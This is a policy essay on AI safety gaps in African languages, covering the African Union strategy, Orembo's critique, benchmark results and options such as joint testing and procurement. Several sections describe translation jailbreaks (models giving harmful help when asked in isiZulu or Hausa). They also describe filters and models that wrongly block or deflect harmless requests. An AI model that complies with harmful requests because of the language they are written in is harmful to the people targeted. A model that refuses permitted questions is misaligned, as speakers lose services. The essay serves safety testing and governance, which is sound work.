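In its section on gender equality, inclusion and diversity, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) warns that generative models in English threaten the continent's linguistic diversity. It recommends investing in AI that can work in local languages.

The safety and security section of the African Union's AI strategy lists threats including cyberattacks, fraud, illegal surveillance, synthetic media and the use of AI in weapons. The list doesn't include weaker refusals of harmful requests in African languages. However, the African Union recommends a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which could easily test for them, and an annual conference on the subject. Elsewhere in the strategy, it calls for technical standards and a larger African role in global AI governance.

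The African Union planned to designate centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026, review progress in 2027, and begin the main projects in 2028. By then, a model released today could be several generations old.

African governments have mostly focused on the economic benefits of AI. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 official speeches and statements along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries. All 13 strongly emphasised development. Attention to safety was high in only two, Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six. When governments discussed safety, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs, and they said little about the risks of increasingly capable models.

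These ratings describe official documents, in which governments may promise more than they can deliver. Segun and colleagues cite an index that covers work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability by governments or other organisations in 41 African countries. It recorded evidence of such work in only 11, and only Kenya combined government policies, government action and work by outside groups.

### Orembo's challenge to the safety agenda

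Liz Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the tests themselves may overlook much of the harm that AI does in Africa. Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She was responding to a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety travels with the technology when countries agree on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo replies that countries have not yet agreed on what safety is.

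She distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. Deployment risks come from how a system interacts with the institutions that use it and the people it affects. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in these settings, because the tests don't cover the institutions around it.

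Orembo also argues that many safety measures depend on other institutions to work. A company's transparency report may lead to changes in a country where journalists investigate it, a regulator can demand answers and courts can order a remedy, but it may change nothing in a country without those safeguards. A standard that works well in London could therefore fail in Lilongwe even if the company fully complies.

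Orembo also points out that national AI safety institutes test advanced models through voluntary arrangements with the companies, and that few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' network. Countries outside it have to rely on results from elsewhere, so harms in their own languages and institutions go largely unmeasured. In her view, more seats at international meetings wouldn't solve this, and Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence. She suggests a regional safety institute under the African Union because 54 national ones would be unrealistic.

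Her point about evidence is convincing, but it doesn't follow that frontier standards should cover every harm on her list. A safety institute can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but giving a welfare claimant a right of appeal is a job for a parliament, a court or a regulator. Some of the narrowness she criticises is a sensible division of labour. Safety institutes have also paid some attention to language, as Kenya's part in their joint exercise shows.

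### Where a language failure belongs

Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks. That classification fits the medical translation tool, where the harm depends on whether a nurse checks the translation and whether the patient can get another opinion. It doesn't fit a translation jailbreak nearly as well. If a model helps with a cyberattack when someone asks in isiZulu, the weakness existed before anyone deployed the model in South Africa, and a person anywhere could exploit it.

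Most language failures have elements of both:

| Failure | What testers can find before release | What local evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon in isiZulu | Whether the model gives useful help | Whether weak local controls make the help more dangerous |
| Unsafe medical advice in Hausa | Errors about common medicines and symptoms | Which local remedies people ask about, and whether they follow the advice |
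| Harmless Yoruba questions blocked by a filter | How often it happens | Which services people lose as a result |
| A medicine mistranslated in a clinic | Mistakes in a sample of medical texts | Whether staff notice and correct them |

The first row draws on an example from the Frontier Model Forum. In a country with few controls on access to biological materials, an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker. Local knowledge can therefore matter even for the risks that safety institutes already study.

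Because of this overlap, African governments can ask for tests in African languages without first persuading anyone to adopt a broader definition of safety. Safety institutes already aim to find out whether models can help people do serious harm, and they can't do that by testing only in English.

### The case against making it a priority

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the gap deserves much of an African government's time. The strongest models show small gaps, and some models are least safe in English. Developers may fix the remaining problems for commercial reasons. Many Africans also use chatbots in English, French or Arabic, so a weakness in Hausa or isiZulu may affect fewer people than the number of speakers suggests.

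Governments also have other urgent demands on their money. Iluobe and Selvan consider the view that AI safety is something of a luxury good, which countries can turn to once they have met basic needs in health, education and infrastructure. They think this partly explains why governments pay little attention to AI safety, but they reply that disinformation, surveillance misuse and job losses are already happening. They also argue that technology companies influence which issues governments see as priorities, so the low attention to safety isn't purely a free choice.

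The first reply is stronger for disinformation than for the language gap, because evidence of disinformation in African elections is much easier to find than evidence of people hurt by a chatbot's weak refusals. The better reply to the luxury argument is that a government could pay for a few weeks of basic language testing without neglecting its hospitals. A full safety institute with secure facilities would be much harder to justify on the language gap alone.

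### How many people the gap affects

Good public figures on chatbot use by language would settle much of the argument. The African Union puts the continent's population at over 1.46 billion, about half of them online, but these figures don't show how many people use chatbots or in which language. Azime and colleagues surveyed native speakers and local technologists in several countries. Most respondents had trouble finding online material in their own languages, and many doubted the quality of Google Translate, but the published results don't include usage shares.

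The companies can best supply the figures, because they can count conversations by language. They promised in New Delhi to publish statistics on AI use, which could help if the companies break the numbers down by language.

Suppose people in one country send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, of which either 2% or 50% are in African languages. Both shares are invented. The table uses the average rates from *TukaBench* to estimate how many extra harmful answers the language gap would cause in each case.

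| Share of requests in African languages | Extra harmful answers, GPT-5.2 | Extra harmful answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 93.5 |

With GPT-5.2, for example, the gap is 9.3% − 5.8% = 3.5 percentage points, and 3.5% of 20 requests is 0.7. The share of requests in African languages makes a 25-fold difference, compared with a fivefold difference from the choice of model.

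However, low use wouldn't necessarily mean low demand. People who speak both English and Igbo may switch to English because the chatbot's Igbo is poor. Those who can't switch are more likely to have had little formal schooling, and they may be less able to spot bad advice. If chatbots improve in African languages, more people will probably use them in those languages, so today's usage figures will understate the number of people who will need protection.

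The security argument doesn't depend on these figures, because an attacker can write prompts in isiZulu even if no isiZulu speakers use the app.

### Whether the gap persists in the strongest models

For ordinary harmful requests, the gap in the best models is now small or even reversed, as the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.8 show. A government that based its case on the 2023 result of 53% for isiZulu would be using outdated evidence.

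The newer results are only partly reassuring. They rely mainly on LLM judges, which may miss harmful answers in African languages. Some strong models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, also deflect many requests that they would refuse in English, and cheaper models can have much larger gaps.

There is much less evidence about the risks that matter most in frontier standards. *TukaBench* and *AfriGuard* mainly cover everyday harms such as fraud, violence and hate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. A small gap on questions about scams doesn't show that safeguards against weapons work as well in Hausa as in English. They may well, because companies put a lot of effort into them, but outsiders have little evidence either way.

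The Forum also says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models or the filters around them. A finished product may therefore do well in a safety test because of a filter that the company could change at any time.

### Evidence of harm

The most serious documented cases involve other kinds of language technology. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's report that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" and confused categories of disease. Mistakes like these could kill someone, but she doesn't name the languages or describe any patient who was hurt.

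Segun and colleagues report that Meta's moderation system failed to flag hate speech and violent content during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. They also say that in 2020 the company's system wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa, which presumably means that 77% of its flags were wrong. Arabic has much more text online than most African languages, so more data alone doesn't guarantee a good filter. These failures show the risk of deploying automated systems without enough local testing. The comparison with chatbots is limited, though, because Meta's system classified people's posts rather than generating its own text.

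Other cases often used to show Africa's exposure to AI have even less to do with refusals. Altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, but that was before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI later banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. Segun and colleagues don't suggest that a weakness in a Ghanaian language played any part.

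None of these cases shows that a chatbot hurt someone because it refused less reliably in an African language. That weakens the claim that the gap is already doing serious damage, but it isn't strong evidence that the gap is harmless. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never learn that it was wrong, and the chat logs belong to the user and the company. Orembo argues that civil society groups often see such harms long before formal reporting systems record them. A simple way to report bad answers in Hausa or Kiswahili would therefore be useful even before a country has a safety institute.

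A lack of known victims also doesn't rule out a role for African states in frontier standards. Developers test whether models help with biological weapons because the possible harm is so great, without waiting for a chatbot-assisted attack. It would be inconsistent to accept that reasoning for English but require known victims before testing in isiZulu. For everyday harms, though, it is fair to ask for evidence before spending a lot of public money.

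### Whether developers will act without pressure

Developers have made progress without any law requiring safety in African languages. Larger markets give them a commercial reason to improve their models' Hausa or Kiswahili, and better comprehension makes it easier to apply safety training. The small gaps in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that at least one company can solve much of the problem.

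Companies have less commercial incentive to improve safety than fluency, since customers notice bad grammar immediately but may never see a missing safeguard. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) describes how, even when companies invest in more languages, the safety work often comes later, with fewer human graders and less red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum's admission that safety training rarely happens outside English supports this.

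The fall in isiZulu jailbreaks since 2023 is weak evidence that companies act unprompted, because researchers had already publicised the weakness. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much that publicity mattered. If it mattered a lot, public testing puts pressure on companies, and improvements may come later in languages without such tests. Academic research alone won't supply the missing tests. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between research on English and on other languages was growing.

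Smaller and poorer language communities have the most reason to doubt that the market will reach them. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) examined 6,003 languages and found that economic conditions and digital infrastructure helped predict how AI developed for a language, even after controlling for its existing AI resources. Segun and colleagues worry that companies will favour a few commercially attractive African languages, creating new inequalities within the continent. Hausa may well get good safeguards without government action, but there is less reason to expect this for Igala or Tumbuka.

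### What African institutions could add

Good tests need native speakers, but a company can hire Yoruba speakers in London or Lagos without involving a government or an African institution. The case for African institutions therefore has to rest on things that companies and foreign safety institutes can't easily buy.

African states can observe directly how people use AI in their countries. A health ministry can find out whether nurses check a chatbot's advice, and a consumer agency can collect complaints about mobile-money scams. African regulators also have legal powers that a foreign safety institute lacks. They can demand documents from a company operating in their country or set conditions for the use of its products in public services.

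Independence is another reason for African states to have their own testers. Developers have a financial interest in good results, and a foreign institute may prioritise threats against its own country. An African tester would have more reason to report deflections and blocked harmless questions, which are minor problems for outsiders but serious ones for local users. The tester would also need to be independent of its own government. Segun and colleagues raise concerns about surveillance and intolerance of opposition in several African countries, and a government could misuse a safety standard to make chatbots refuse legitimate political questions.

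African groups that want to test frontier models are shorter of people to translate requests and grade answers, and of permission to test models before release, than of computing power. Segun and colleagues say that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of these models. But a tester who sends isiZulu requests to a commercial chatbot uses the company's computers and pays only for the answers.

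### The content of standards and the testing of compliance

The safety gap in African languages gives African states a strong claim to influence how models are tested. They can reasonably ask which languages a company tested, who graded the answers, and whether results are available for each language. Cohere notes that developers don't always say how many languages their models cover or name them. Publishing a list would be an easy first step, since it would show users and governments which languages nobody has checked.

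The gap gives African states a narrower case for rewriting the standards themselves, because most rules about dangerous help already apply in any language. But standards need to specify which languages a company must test and what counts as a pass, and those details could make a large difference to African users.

The Frontier Model Forum's "minimum safety floor" for low-resource languages is undefined. If the floor were only an attack success rate below 10%, a model that answered every Hausa request with gibberish, or refused every request, would pass with a rate of 0%. A useful floor would also require the model to answer a reasonable share of harmless requests. African states have a direct interest in adding that requirement, because a country concerned only with attackers has little reason to ask for it.

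The language gap gives African states no special claim to a say in other safety questions, such as how much help with a weapon is too much or when a company should stop training a model. They may deserve a say in those because the consequences would affect them too, but this would be true even if every model were equally safe in every language.

### The means open to states

African governments have at least four ways to act without waiting for a global agreement. Each reaches different products and requires different resources.

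| Means | What it reaches | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Public models, and others that companies agree to share | Native speakers and partner institutes | Testers can't force a company to fix a fault |
| Procurement terms | Products that the state buys | A tester and a contract worth winning | Most consumer apps are unaffected |
| National rules | Any product offered in the country | A regulator that can enforce them | Companies may drop a language or leave |
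| Funding for language data | Future models and tests | Money and the cooperation of speakers | Developers may not use the data for safety |

Joint testing makes the most sense at a regional level because many African languages cross borders. Nigeria and Niger could share a Hausa test, and several East African countries could share one in Kiswahili. Azime and colleagues' top two readiness groups contain 25 languages, the minimum that Segun and colleagues want to cover. Kenya already has experience of joint testing. Orembo says that the country's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new AI applications, but that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems independently.

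Procurement is probably the quickest way to turn test results into obligations. A health ministry buying a chatbot could require separate figures for harmful answers, deflections and wrongful refusals in its patients' main languages, and a new test whenever the company replaces the model. Rwanda's AI policy already proposes procurement guidelines to support trustworthy AI, according to Segun and colleagues. A small country might have little bargaining power alone, but several ministries could use the same terms. The supplier might still meet those terms by adding a filter to that one product, which would protect patients but leave the underlying model unchanged.

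National rules could reach consumer apps as well. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* urges governments to make linguistic equity a firm safety requirement. Taken literally, this would require equal performance in more than 2,000 African languages, which is impossible for now, and a company could respond by making its chatbot reject the languages it handles worst. A duty to test a short list of widely spoken languages and publish the results would be more realistic. Even that would need enforcement, which Segun and colleagues say is already a problem for many African data protection laws.

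Funding for language data has the widest benefits, because better text and speech collections also help with education, translation and health services. It is also the slowest option, and if mismatched generalisation is right, a model that learns a little Twi may at first become less safe. Governments that pay for general Twi text should therefore pay for Twi safety examples as well, and for a test to check the result. They should involve Twi speakers in deciding how companies may use the material. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that projects to cover more languages can improve test scores without serving the communities that speak them.
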